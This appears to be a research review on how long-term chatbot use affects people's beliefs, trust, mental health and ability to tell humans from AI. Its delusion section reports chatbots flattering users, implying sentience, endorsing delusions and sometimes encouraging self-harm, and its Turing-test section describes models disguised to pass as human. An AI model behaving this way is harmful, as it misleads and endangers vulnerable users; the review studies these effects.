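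| Block | Bias with a fixed AI | Bias with an AI retrained after every block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 38.3 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 50 (the maximum) |

The right-hand column is a worst case. No chatbot is retrained that often, and an AI trained on accurate answers would not amplify the bias at all. People also correct their own biases. Before they used the AI, participants began with a slight bias towards answering "sad" and lost it within a few blocks. If people lost their bias as fast as they learned it, an AI that was never retrained would move them only halfway to its own bias.

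Glickman and Sharot measured the bias while the program was still giving its answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the bias would have lasted until the next day. Judging faces is also very different from holding a belief one cares about. In another of their experiments, people who had looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men, became more likely to pick a white man as the probable manager. Social stereotypes can evidently spread in the same way, although a chatbot would have to raise the subject often, and the assistant in the basic income trial rarely did.

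### Delusions that develop in conversation

Some users are exposed to the same false idea repeatedly because they keep returning to it. A delusion is a belief that someone holds despite clear evidence against it. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who became convinced, over weeks of conversation, that their chatbot was conscious or that they had made a world-changing discovery. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chats of 19 such people, 391,562 messages in all. Where the model was known, most chats were with GPT-4o.

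About half the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and all of them had treated the chatbot as sentient. The chatbot described the user or their ideas as greatly significant in 37.5% of its messages, and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 10% of the time. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

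*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same logs to estimate who influenced whom. The researchers assumed that every delusional message makes later ones more likely and that this influence fades at a steady rate. The table shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another. These figures were calculated from the published estimates of the influence's strength and half-life, assuming that it begins to fade before the next turn.

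| Influence | Half-life, in turns | Odds on the next turn | Odds three turns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| User on own later messages | 2.4 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.5 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

In a typical log, the chatbot had about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion if nothing delusional had come before. One delusional message from the user raised this to 21% on the next turn, and three turns later it was almost back to 7%. The chatbot's own messages had a longer-lasting effect that could accumulate. After five endorsements in a row, the effect of its own messages alone would raise the chance of a sixth to about 60%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp increases in delusional talk and chatbots keep it going, mostly by staying consistent with what they have already written.

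In two tests, some models responded more dangerously in longer conversations. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) played a lonely, depressed user who came to believe that reality was a simulation. They gave five models all or part of the same 116-turn conversation, then asked questions such as whether the user should stop taking his medication. On a scale of risky behaviour from 0 to 3, GPT-4o scored 0.77 without the earlier conversation and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead intervened more firmly as the evidence that the user was unwell built up. The researchers mostly collected only one answer to each question, but human raters who did not know which model had written an answer generally agreed on the scores.

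The other test used real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the logs to newer models and recorded their replies. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. Newer models were not always better. Delusional content appeared in 32% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% from the later GPT-4o, and 16% from GPT-5.4. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, but they show that developers can reduce the problem.

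### Documented cases and proof of cause

In the logs, chatbots endorsed delusions, sometimes with terrible consequences, but this does not establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. Moore, Anthis and colleagues recruited people, many through a support group, who already believed a chatbot had harmed them, and left out logs without signs of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

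Mehta and colleagues found that their model fitted the logs much better if it allowed the chatbot to influence the user. This is consistent with chatbots reinforcing delusions but does not prove it. Someone entering a manic episode might write more delusional messages every hour whatever the chatbot replied, and the chatbot's messages could still help to predict the user's next one. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. The researchers also note that radio and television supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them, although, unlike chatbots, they could not reply to people and agree with them.

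According to Nicholls and colleagues, reports of delusions linked to GPT-4o were infrequent until a year after its release, when updates had made it more sycophantic. This timing is some further evidence that sycophancy contributes to delusions, but newspapers had also begun to cover the subject, which may have prompted people to come forward.

Severe cases seem to affect a small share of users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. At the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in December 2026, the same share would be about 840,000 people. But the World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people, so hundreds of thousands of users would probably show such signs even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI's figure therefore does not show how many people became unwell because of ChatGPT. A review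 of psychiatrists' notes described by Moore, Anthis and colleagues found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, but it also could not separate people made ill by a chatbot from people who were already ill.

The chat logs also cannot show how long the beliefs last, because the logs end when the user stops typing. Someone who then talks to a sister or a doctor may recover within days, or may keep the beliefs for years.

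### Trust in chatbots

People seem to trust a chatbot more as they get used to it. During the first four weeks on Velez and colleagues' platform, before any hidden persuasion began, average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. These users were paid to complete weekly tasks, and the average includes only those who stayed active, so it may leave out people who came to distrust the platform.

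In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days, they came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the chatbot had any information about them, so familiarity with the chatbot mattered more than personalisation.

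People can lose trust in a program if they notice its errors. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it than on a human, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Forecasting mistakes eventually become apparent, but someone who gets bad advice about their marriage may never find out that it was bad. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people adopted the program's errors because they had no indication that its answers were wrong.

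People can also grow wary of a chatbot without reporting less trust in it. In the basic income trial, users whose chatbot had the hidden instructions trusted the platform as much as the control group did, but they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

People who confide in chatbots may trust them mainly for reasons other than accuracy. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected two weeks of diaries from 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly, then interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience. They also trusted a chatbot because its personalised replies had made it familiar, and because they felt in control of the conversation. Its warm, personal language encouraged this trust but also seemed to make it harder to remember that they were talking to a machine. All the participants were already frequent users, so the study can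 explain why they trusted AI but not whether their trust would grow.

Companies often make chatbots seem more human, and many people expect this to increase trust everywhere. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 people in six countries. Some talked to a chatbot with a name, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm manner, and others talked to a plainly mechanical one. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and a game where people decide how much real money to entrust to a partner who may not return it.

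The same humanlike design could increase trust in one country and reduce it in another. This may be partly because it made the chatbot seem significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, so there was less reason to expect trust to change in those last three countries. The conversations lasted only a few minutes, and a manner that seems odd at first might become reassuring after a month, or a reassuring one might come to seem odd.

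### Trust in friends and experts

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the five days how comfortable they would be seeking advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than any of the humans. Participants whose chatbot had no information about them, and those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, also became less comfortable asking people, including experts.

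Users of a third version, which had access to their answers to a long questionnaire, showed no such fall. At the end, they were 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than users of the chatbot with no information. The difference for friends was 0.25 points, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts seems like a machine, whereas one that remembers previous conversations seems like a person and so competes with people. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested.

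Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so some of the fall might also have occurred in people who only answered the same questions twice. Comfort also isn't quite the same as trust. A woman may think her friend gives excellent advice but feel embarrassed to ask. A chatbot that spares her the embarrassment could make her less comfortable asking her friend without lowering her opinion of her friend. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of flattering chatbots makes the result more plausible, because people's preference for taking problems to those close to them also weakened.

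No published panel study appears to have tracked chatbot users' trust in doctors, scientists or friends for a year or more. The twelve-month surveys by Folk and Dunn and by Zhang and colleagues measured loneliness, social connection and well-being. Results from five days of relationship advice can suggest whether trust in people might rise or fall, but not its long-term level.

### Speaking and thinking alike

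If millions of people learn from the same few chatbots, they may come to resemble one another on subjects where the chatbots answer everyone in the same way. Under the rule for learning a bias, if two people each move 14% of the way towards the same AI's position, the gap between them also shrinks by 14%. A chatbot that flatters people by mirroring each user's view would leave the gap unchanged, and one that exaggerates each user's view would widen it.

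Convergence is most likely in style, because a chatbot's way of writing is present in every reply, whereas its view of basic income came up in one conversation in thirty. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in podcasts and academic talks on YouTube soon after its release. Some speakers were probably reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, which would change their talks without changing their everyday speech. It is also impossible to tell from the recordings who used chatbots, since people pick up fashionable words from one another.

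In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but their stories were more alike than those of writers working alone. The researchers did not ask the writers for another story without AI ideas, so the similarity may have lasted only as long as the help.

There is also some evidence that AI writing assistants can change people's opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey immediately afterwards. The fading that Velez and colleagues measured on the same subject suggests that part of the change would have disappeared within weeks. However, someone who writes with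 the same assistant every day would encounter its opinion again before the last change had faded.

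## Judging who is human and what has a mind

Chatbots are getting better at writing like people, and people may be picking up words that chatbots often use, so it is becoming harder to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a message. Regular users might get better at spotting chatbot writing because they read so much of it, or they might get worse because that writing comes to seem normal. They might also grow suspicious and mistake people for machines. Believing that a chatbot has a mind is a separate matter, since someone can know that Replika is a program and still believe it has feelings.

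### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing. In a simpler version, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human.

Jones and Bergen ran the simpler version of the Turing test online in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games at best, and real people in 66%. They repeated the test under controlled conditions, with five-minute conversations, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They judged real people to be human 67% of the time, which means they mistook about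 a third of them for machines.

The pair then ran Turing's original version of the test with 284 students and online workers in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when the model had been told to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, they picked it in only 36% of games, and they picked GPT-4o without a persona in 21%, about as often as ELIZA. The 73% result therefore applies to software that somebody has deliberately disguised, such as a scammer's chatbot, and an ordinary assistant is much easier to recognise.

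Even when conversations lasted fifteen minutes, judges picked GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). Bergen told Dolan that models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so.

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 casts doubt on this limitation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave GPT-5.2 a description of the game and had it write its own instructions for passing as human. They expected it to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and spoken Finnish is very different from written Finnish. The 36 judges played for 30 to 100 minutes, after which 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, this is only weak evidence that judges do no better than guessing.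 By a rough calculation from the reported spread, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong.

Imitating a particular person is harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that used ten years of one author's private messages to imitate that author in conversations with friends and colleagues. When the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, judges took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the real author, they correctly identified the author in 13 of 20. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and could not ask about shared memories, as a suspicious friend would.

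In 2025, people could still usually tell AI voices from human ones. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 397 people listen to recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds and say whether one speaker was human. Listeners took the nine voice systems for people between 7% and 31% of the time, and real speakers 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' words made sense, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. Data collection ended in September 2025, and newer voices may pass for human more often.

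### Misleading clues

Most judges in the American experiments made small talk or asked about feelings, opinions and experiences. They usually explained their verdicts by citing writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. Questions about the weather or human experiences were the least effective at telling people from models. Jones and Bergen note that models have learned from a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe these things easily.

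Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, typed nonsense, or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and the people who tried them may have been better judges to begin with. Not knowing something was also a fairly good sign that the partner was human, so a model has to leave most of its knowledge out of its answers to pass.

The Finnish judges relied heavily on colloquial language, which misled them. Segersven and Henttonen scored each method from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing. Judgments based on writing style scored −0.35. Those based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those based on the known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, though this last figure was not quite significant. In one game the judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old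 selves. One answer included the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" and lacked a comma, and the other recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided the first player was human because of the writing style, which the researchers give as an example of how the method fails. Judges who asked about personal life were less confident at the end, although their method was one of the better ones.

Personal details mislead readers too. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 people read dating, job and holiday-rental profiles. The readers could not tell which ones an AI had written, and they tended to treat the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. The researchers then used these habits to select AI-written profiles that readers judged human more often than profiles written by people.

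People also tend to think that a human made the things they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or an AI. The median score was 60%. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. They chose their favourites after judging the pictures, so they may have liked a picture more because they already thought a person had made it. But the same pattern appeared in an experiment where 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of guessing that a human wrote the poem, even though readers rated the AI poems higher on average.

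If people take a pleasant, attentive reply as a sign of a person, that is a serious weakness in how they judge chatbots, because developers train chatbots to please their users, and that training also makes them seem human.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A judge who mistakes fewer AIs for people may have become more skilled or just more suspicious. Psychologists distinguish the two using signal detection theory, which compares how often each judge accepts real people as human with how often they accept AIs as human.

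d-prime = z(share of people accepted) − z(share of AIs accepted)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of people accepted) + z(share of AIs accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52. D-prime measures how well someone can tell people from machines, and 0 means not at all. The criterion measures how much evidence they need before they say "human". A negative criterion means they say it readily, and a positive one means they are reluctant to.

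Suppose a woman on a dating site accepts 80% of real people and 50% of AIs as human. A year later, after reading a lot about chatbot scams, she accepts 60% of people and 30% of AIs.

| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Real people accepted | 80% | 60% |
| AIs accepted | 50% | 30% |
| D-prime | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Criterion | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| Correct, if half her matches are AIs | 65% | 65% |
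| Real people rejected, out of 95 | 19 | 38 |
| AIs accepted, out of 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

She is no better at telling people from AIs than before, though she might feel that she is, because far fewer AIs now fool her. She also rejects twice as many real people. If 95 of every 100 matches are real, she now turns away 19 more people to avoid one more AI. That may still be sensible if the AI would have stolen her savings.

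Jones told Dolan that people should be much less confident that the strangers they meet online are human. Following this advice makes people less likely to judge a stranger human (a change in criterion) without making them better at telling humans from chatbots (d-prime). Whether the advice is good depends on how common disguised chatbots are and how harmful mistakes are.

The same calculation makes published results easier to compare. In the 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, participants judged 67% of people and 54% of GPT-4's conversations to be human, which gives a d-prime of 0.34 for GPT-4, compared with 1.21 for ELIZA. Listeners in the speech experiment had a d-prime of at least 1.0 even against the most convincing voice system.

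*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) shows how misleading accuracy alone can be. Participants judged whether a hidden person or GPT-4o-mini was choosing the words of a robot with a synthetic voice. Each of the 34 participants dealt with one kind of operator and made four judgments. They were right in 53 of 68 cases (78%) when AI ran the robot, but in only 18 of 68 (26%) when a person did, because they mostly answered "AI" in both conditions. Their d-prime, which measures how well they could tell the two apart, was about 0.14, and their criterion, which measures bias towards one answer, was about 0.70.

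Newer models are harder to tell from people. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and one by a model. When people had to pick the human answer, d-prime, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. For an unbiased judge, that means going from about 71% correct to about 55%, if the researchers used the standard formula. When people had to pick the AI's answer, d-prime fell from 1.36 to 0.77. The two tasks are logically the same because each pair had one answer of each kind, so people seem to notice what is odd about a machine's answer more easily than what is human about a person's.

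The texts still differed. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation sorted 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs correctly, and GPT-5 reached a d-prime of about 2 as a judge. People failed to use the available clues, so training could in principle help them.

### Does experience help?

In the speech experiment, the people most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than demographics. But younger listeners were also more accurate, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in education, hearing or patience with online games.

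*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also reports learning, but within a single session. In the study, 154 people rated news fragments, about six each, on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Average scores fell early in the session, which the researchers interpret as people getting better at detecting AI. But a lower score means "more human", so the fall may only mean that people became more inclined to rate texts as human. If they had learned to tell the two apart, their scores for machine text should have risen while their scores for human text fell. Overall, their scores for human and machine texts did not differ significantly.

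Hriscu and colleagues found no such improvement, since accuracy was the same whichever task the robot did and whether or not it moved. However, this is a weak test of whether practice helps, because each participant met the same kind of operator all four times and had nothing to compare it with.

The best evidence for learning comes from *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), in which 254 Czech speakers tried to pick the human-written text in a series of text pairs. Those told immediately whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging how confident to be. Those who got no feedback made most of their mistakes when they felt most confident.

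| Study | People | Task | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Gao and colleagues | 397 | Judge speakers in short recordings | Points and a leaderboard | People more familiar with AI were more accurate |
| Loth and colleagues | 154 | Rate news fragments | Immediate, according to the researchers | Ratings drifted towards "human" |
| Hriscu and colleagues | 34 | Talk to a robot four times | None reported | 52% right, with no difference between interactions |
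| *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* | 254 | Pick the human text from a pair | Immediate for some participants | Only people with feedback clearly improved |

The studies differ in task, size and definition of experience, so they contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Practice with feedback makes people better at detecting AI, at least within a session. Chatbot use alone has a weaker and less consistent link to detection. In 2023 Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better judges. In their 2026 experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy consistently. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues found that frequent users did better in one of four comparisons, picking out the AI's answer when the model was GPT-5. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025)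 describes a study by Chein and colleagues in which reasoning ability predicted detection but smartphone and social media use did not.

Some heavy users are very good at telling AI writing from human writing. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer reported that the majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. But these five people were carefully chosen, and whole articles offer many more clues than a text message. Longer texts are not always easier to judge. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people judging online group discussions did better as threads grew to eight posts, but they were close to guessing at sixteen, perhaps because their attention wandered.

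Everyday chatbot use may teach people only part of what they need to tell machines from humans. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that a machine is answering, so they learn its usual style. But nobody tells them when a stranger's friendly message came from a disguised chatbot, so they don't learn to spot the cases that matter most for this skill. What they learn can also go out of date. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers stood out mainly for their length, while GPT-5's were closer to human length and differed more in punctuation and the lack of typos. A person who learned in 2023 that long answers come from machines would now often be wrong.

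### Real people taken for machines

Suspecting someone of using AI to write their messages can damage a relationship even if the suspicion is mistaken. In an experiment that Jess Hohenstein and colleagues published in 2023, pairs of strangers discussed a policy question in a messaging app that sometimes offered ready-made replies written by AI. People who used these replies seemed more cooperative to their partners. But the more someone suspected a partner of using them, the less cooperative and friendly they found that partner, whether or not the suspicion was correct.

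The researchers randomised who could use the replies but not who was suspected of using them, so the dislike may have come before the suspicion. Chen and colleagues' results make that plausible, because people who attribute what they like to a human may also attribute what they dislike to a machine.

Experiments with labels avoid this problem because the researchers decide what people believe about the author. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) summarises two sets of these experiments, in which people found identical messages less empathic and supportive if they thought an AI had written them. In one set, people felt less supported even if they only suspected, without prompting, that AI had been involved. In the other, by Yidan Yin and colleagues, AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did until they learned the source. A friend who writes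 a careful message of condolence could therefore get much less credit for it if the recipient suspects a chatbot wrote it.

Suspicion may damage trust most when people know that some messages are written by people and some by AI, as is now the case for most people's messages. In a 2019 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people to rate how much they trusted Airbnb hosts from their profiles. Participants trusted the hosts about as much when they believed AI had written all the profiles as when they believed people had. But when participants believed the profiles were a mixture, they had less trust in the hosts they suspected of using AI.

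Vu and colleagues' own study shows how easily people can suspect a real person of being an AI. They told 27 computer science students that they would have two half-hour tutoring sessions by text, one with a human and one with an AI, but the same researcher was the tutor in both. Thirteen students remarked on how similar the two tutors seemed, and several thought the "human" sounded like AI because of the enthusiastic tone, capital letters and correct punctuation. One said that either the human was trying hard to imitate an AI "or it was AI".

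The students were partly right, since the tutor was using a list of prepared phrases. But many teachers and customer service staff also use stock phrases, and a good tutor is often enthusiastic. The study also shows that the signs people look for have partly reversed. Warmth in an anonymous partner can suggest a human, but some students now associate cheerful encouragement in perfect grammar with ChatGPT.

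The "AI" label probably also reduced students' goodwill towards the tutor. They rated their relationship with the tutor at 19 out of 24 when they believed it was human and 16 when they believed it was AI, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Eleven of the students questioned whether an AI could really care about them. Some of them also felt more pressure with the "human" tutor and worried about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

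These experiments each lasted between a few minutes and an hour and a half, and most involved strangers. Friends can clear up a suspicion with, for example, a phone call. If people grow more suspicious over the years without getting better at telling humans from chatbots, those who write to strangers, such as job applicants and people on dating sites, are the most likely to suffer. They might start leaving in typos to prove they are human, although chatbots can copy that.

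### Deciding whether a chatbot has a mind

Researchers can check whether people correctly tell humans from AI, but not whether they are right about an AI being conscious, because scientists and philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires and whether a computer program could have it. A study can therefore show that people have become more likely to think a machine has a mind, but not whether their judgment has become better or worse.

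A month of conversation with a chatbot can change how readily people see AI as conscious. In a British trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people used friendlier, relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot and others used colder, relationship-avoiding versions of it. At the end of the month, those who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated AI 11.0 points higher on a 100-point scale of how conscious it seemed. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, is aware of itself, and feels emotions, pleasure and pain. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious.

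The difference between 11 points and 5 makes sense, because something can seem true to people who know it isn't, as when a ventriloquist's dummy seems to talk. Talking about personal matters also made AI seem more conscious, by 5.4 points, as did using a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, by 4.5 points. The friendlier versions moved people 14.5 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, though on average they still thought of it more as a tool. People formed this view within a week, and it hardly changed after that.

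Participants may have believed the friendly versions' claims to have feelings and experiences, or the growing bond may have made the chatbot seem more like a person. The trial cannot separate these two explanations. It also had no group that never talked to AI, so the colder versions may have lowered belief while the friendlier ones raised it.

Among people who had only one conversation, the friendly versions raised belief that AI is conscious by 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people change their minds about AI in general only after repeated conversations. But this group answered the question about a month after their conversation, whereas people in the month-long trial answered at the end of their last week. A single conversation could have changed people's beliefs for a few days, and the change could have disappeared by the time they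 were asked. The 4.9-point difference might also have faded if the researchers had waited another month.

Estimates of how many people see a mind in AI vary widely, partly because surveys ask different questions. Kirk and colleagues cite global surveys in which a third of people had felt that an AI seemed conscious. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans in 2023 how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and about two-thirds said it had at least some capacity for them.

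Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Frequent use may make a chatbot seem more conscious, or people who readily see minds in machines may enjoy talking to them more. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial gives some support to the second explanation, since people who had wanted more social connection before the trial later saw the chatbot as more human. The British trial shows that a chatbot's manner affects what people believe about it. It provides much less evidence about whether the amount of use matters, because everyone in the month-long trial talked to their chatbot for about the same time.

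## Research designs that could measure effects over years

To measure the effects of years of chatbot use, researchers need to compare similar groups whose use differs over that time, and keep measuring everyone in them. Few studies have managed this for even six months. In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, urged specialists in language models to treat this as their problem too. They called for measures of how users change over repeated conversations, long-term datasets, and training methods that account for long-term harm as well as immediate approval.

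One example is a user who shows signs of a mental health problem ten times. If this happens within one conversation, the user may be curious, but if it happens over ten weekly conversations, the user may be at growing risk. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so anyone who ignores the dates could not tell them apart.

### Assigning a chatbot or a dose

The main difficulty in a long trial that assigns people a chatbot is maintaining a difference in use between the groups. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) followed 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress for six months. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines exercises and a mood diary with a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

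Among the women with access, 82% used the app in the first week, 36% in week 8, and 10% in week 26. Yet after six months their mental health was still 0.25 standard deviations better than that of the women without access, compared with about 0.30 after one month. They also felt less isolated. The researchers had randomly assigned some of the women with access to keep full access for six months instead of three. Longer access raised use by 39% but brought no further benefit, so the women probably gained most from habits they picked up early, such as better sleep routines.

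Other researchers could copy that second round of random assignment, because it separates the effect of starting to use a chatbot from the effect of continuing to use it. The results are weak evidence about companion chatbots, because Mindsurf's chatbot covers only mental health and directs people to exercises, and the women had answered advertisements about emotional well-being.

Researchers can also assign people different levels of exposure. Kirk and colleagues gave each person a chatbot with one of five levels of friendliness, and 89% completed the four weeks. A longer trial could instead vary how long people chat each day. Making people chat for an hour a day for a year would be hard to justify if the researchers suspect that this is harmful. Limiting use is easier to defend, and software could cap heavy users at ten, thirty or sixty minutes a day.

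### Taking chatbots away more than once

A two-week break from AI can only reveal changes that reverse within two weeks. A year-long break would reveal more, but few people would agree to one. Even for a two-week trial, Zhao and colleagues had to screen 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants. At the $40 a week they paid, a year-long break would cost $2,080 per person.

Short breaks at randomly chosen times could show whether the effects of chatbot use build up. Researchers could recruit people who have just started using chatbots regularly and randomly assign them to take a two-week break after either six months or three years. Those not on a break would serve as the comparison group. If the later break reduced loneliness more, the effect of chatbots had probably grown. If it reduced loneliness less, people might have adapted to chatbots or lost touch with friends they could have turned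 to during the break.

### Encouraging people to use a chatbot

In an encouragement design, researchers ask a randomly chosen group to use something, and people are free to ignore the request. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

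The people asked to chat rated the conversations as pleasant, but they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, and ate more dinners alone. This is the strongest experimental evidence so far that personal conversations with ordinary chatbots can make people lonelier.

Earlier trials may have been too small to detect the effect. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan*, Fréget and colleagues expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, an effect had to be several times larger to be distinguishable from chance. The effects in France could therefore be statistically clear but small.

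Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call somebody. But thinking about one's problems every day might have the same effect without AI. A third group that wrote a daily diary, like the one in the UBC trial of the chatbot Sam, would help to show whether the AI was responsible.

An encouragement design assumes that asking people to use chatbots affects them only by changing how much they use AI. It also measures the effect only on people who changed their habits because they were asked. People already confiding in ChatGPT every night would have done so anyway, so the result may not apply to them. Another problem over several years is that the two groups' chatbot use becomes more similar, as people who were asked to chat lose interest and people in the other group start using chatbots on their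 own.

### Outages, product changes and bans

Companies and governments sometimes change access to chatbots for reasons unrelated to users' loneliness. An outage of a few hours might show whether people ring a friend when ChatGPT is down, but it can't show how years of use affect them.

Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004, and in 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the differences in timing to show that it had worsened students' mental health. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so researchers cannot compare places in this way. Companies could make such comparisons possible by releasing new features, such as a longer memory, in different regions at randomly chosen times.

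Without such differences in timing, researchers have to find a comparison group that the technology should have affected less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly. If people had started asking ChatGPT instead of each other, posts there should have fallen relative to other communities. Monthly posts rose by about 5%, which was not statistically significant, and the interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Other researchers had found falls of 8% in Reddit advice communities and 25% on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask questions.

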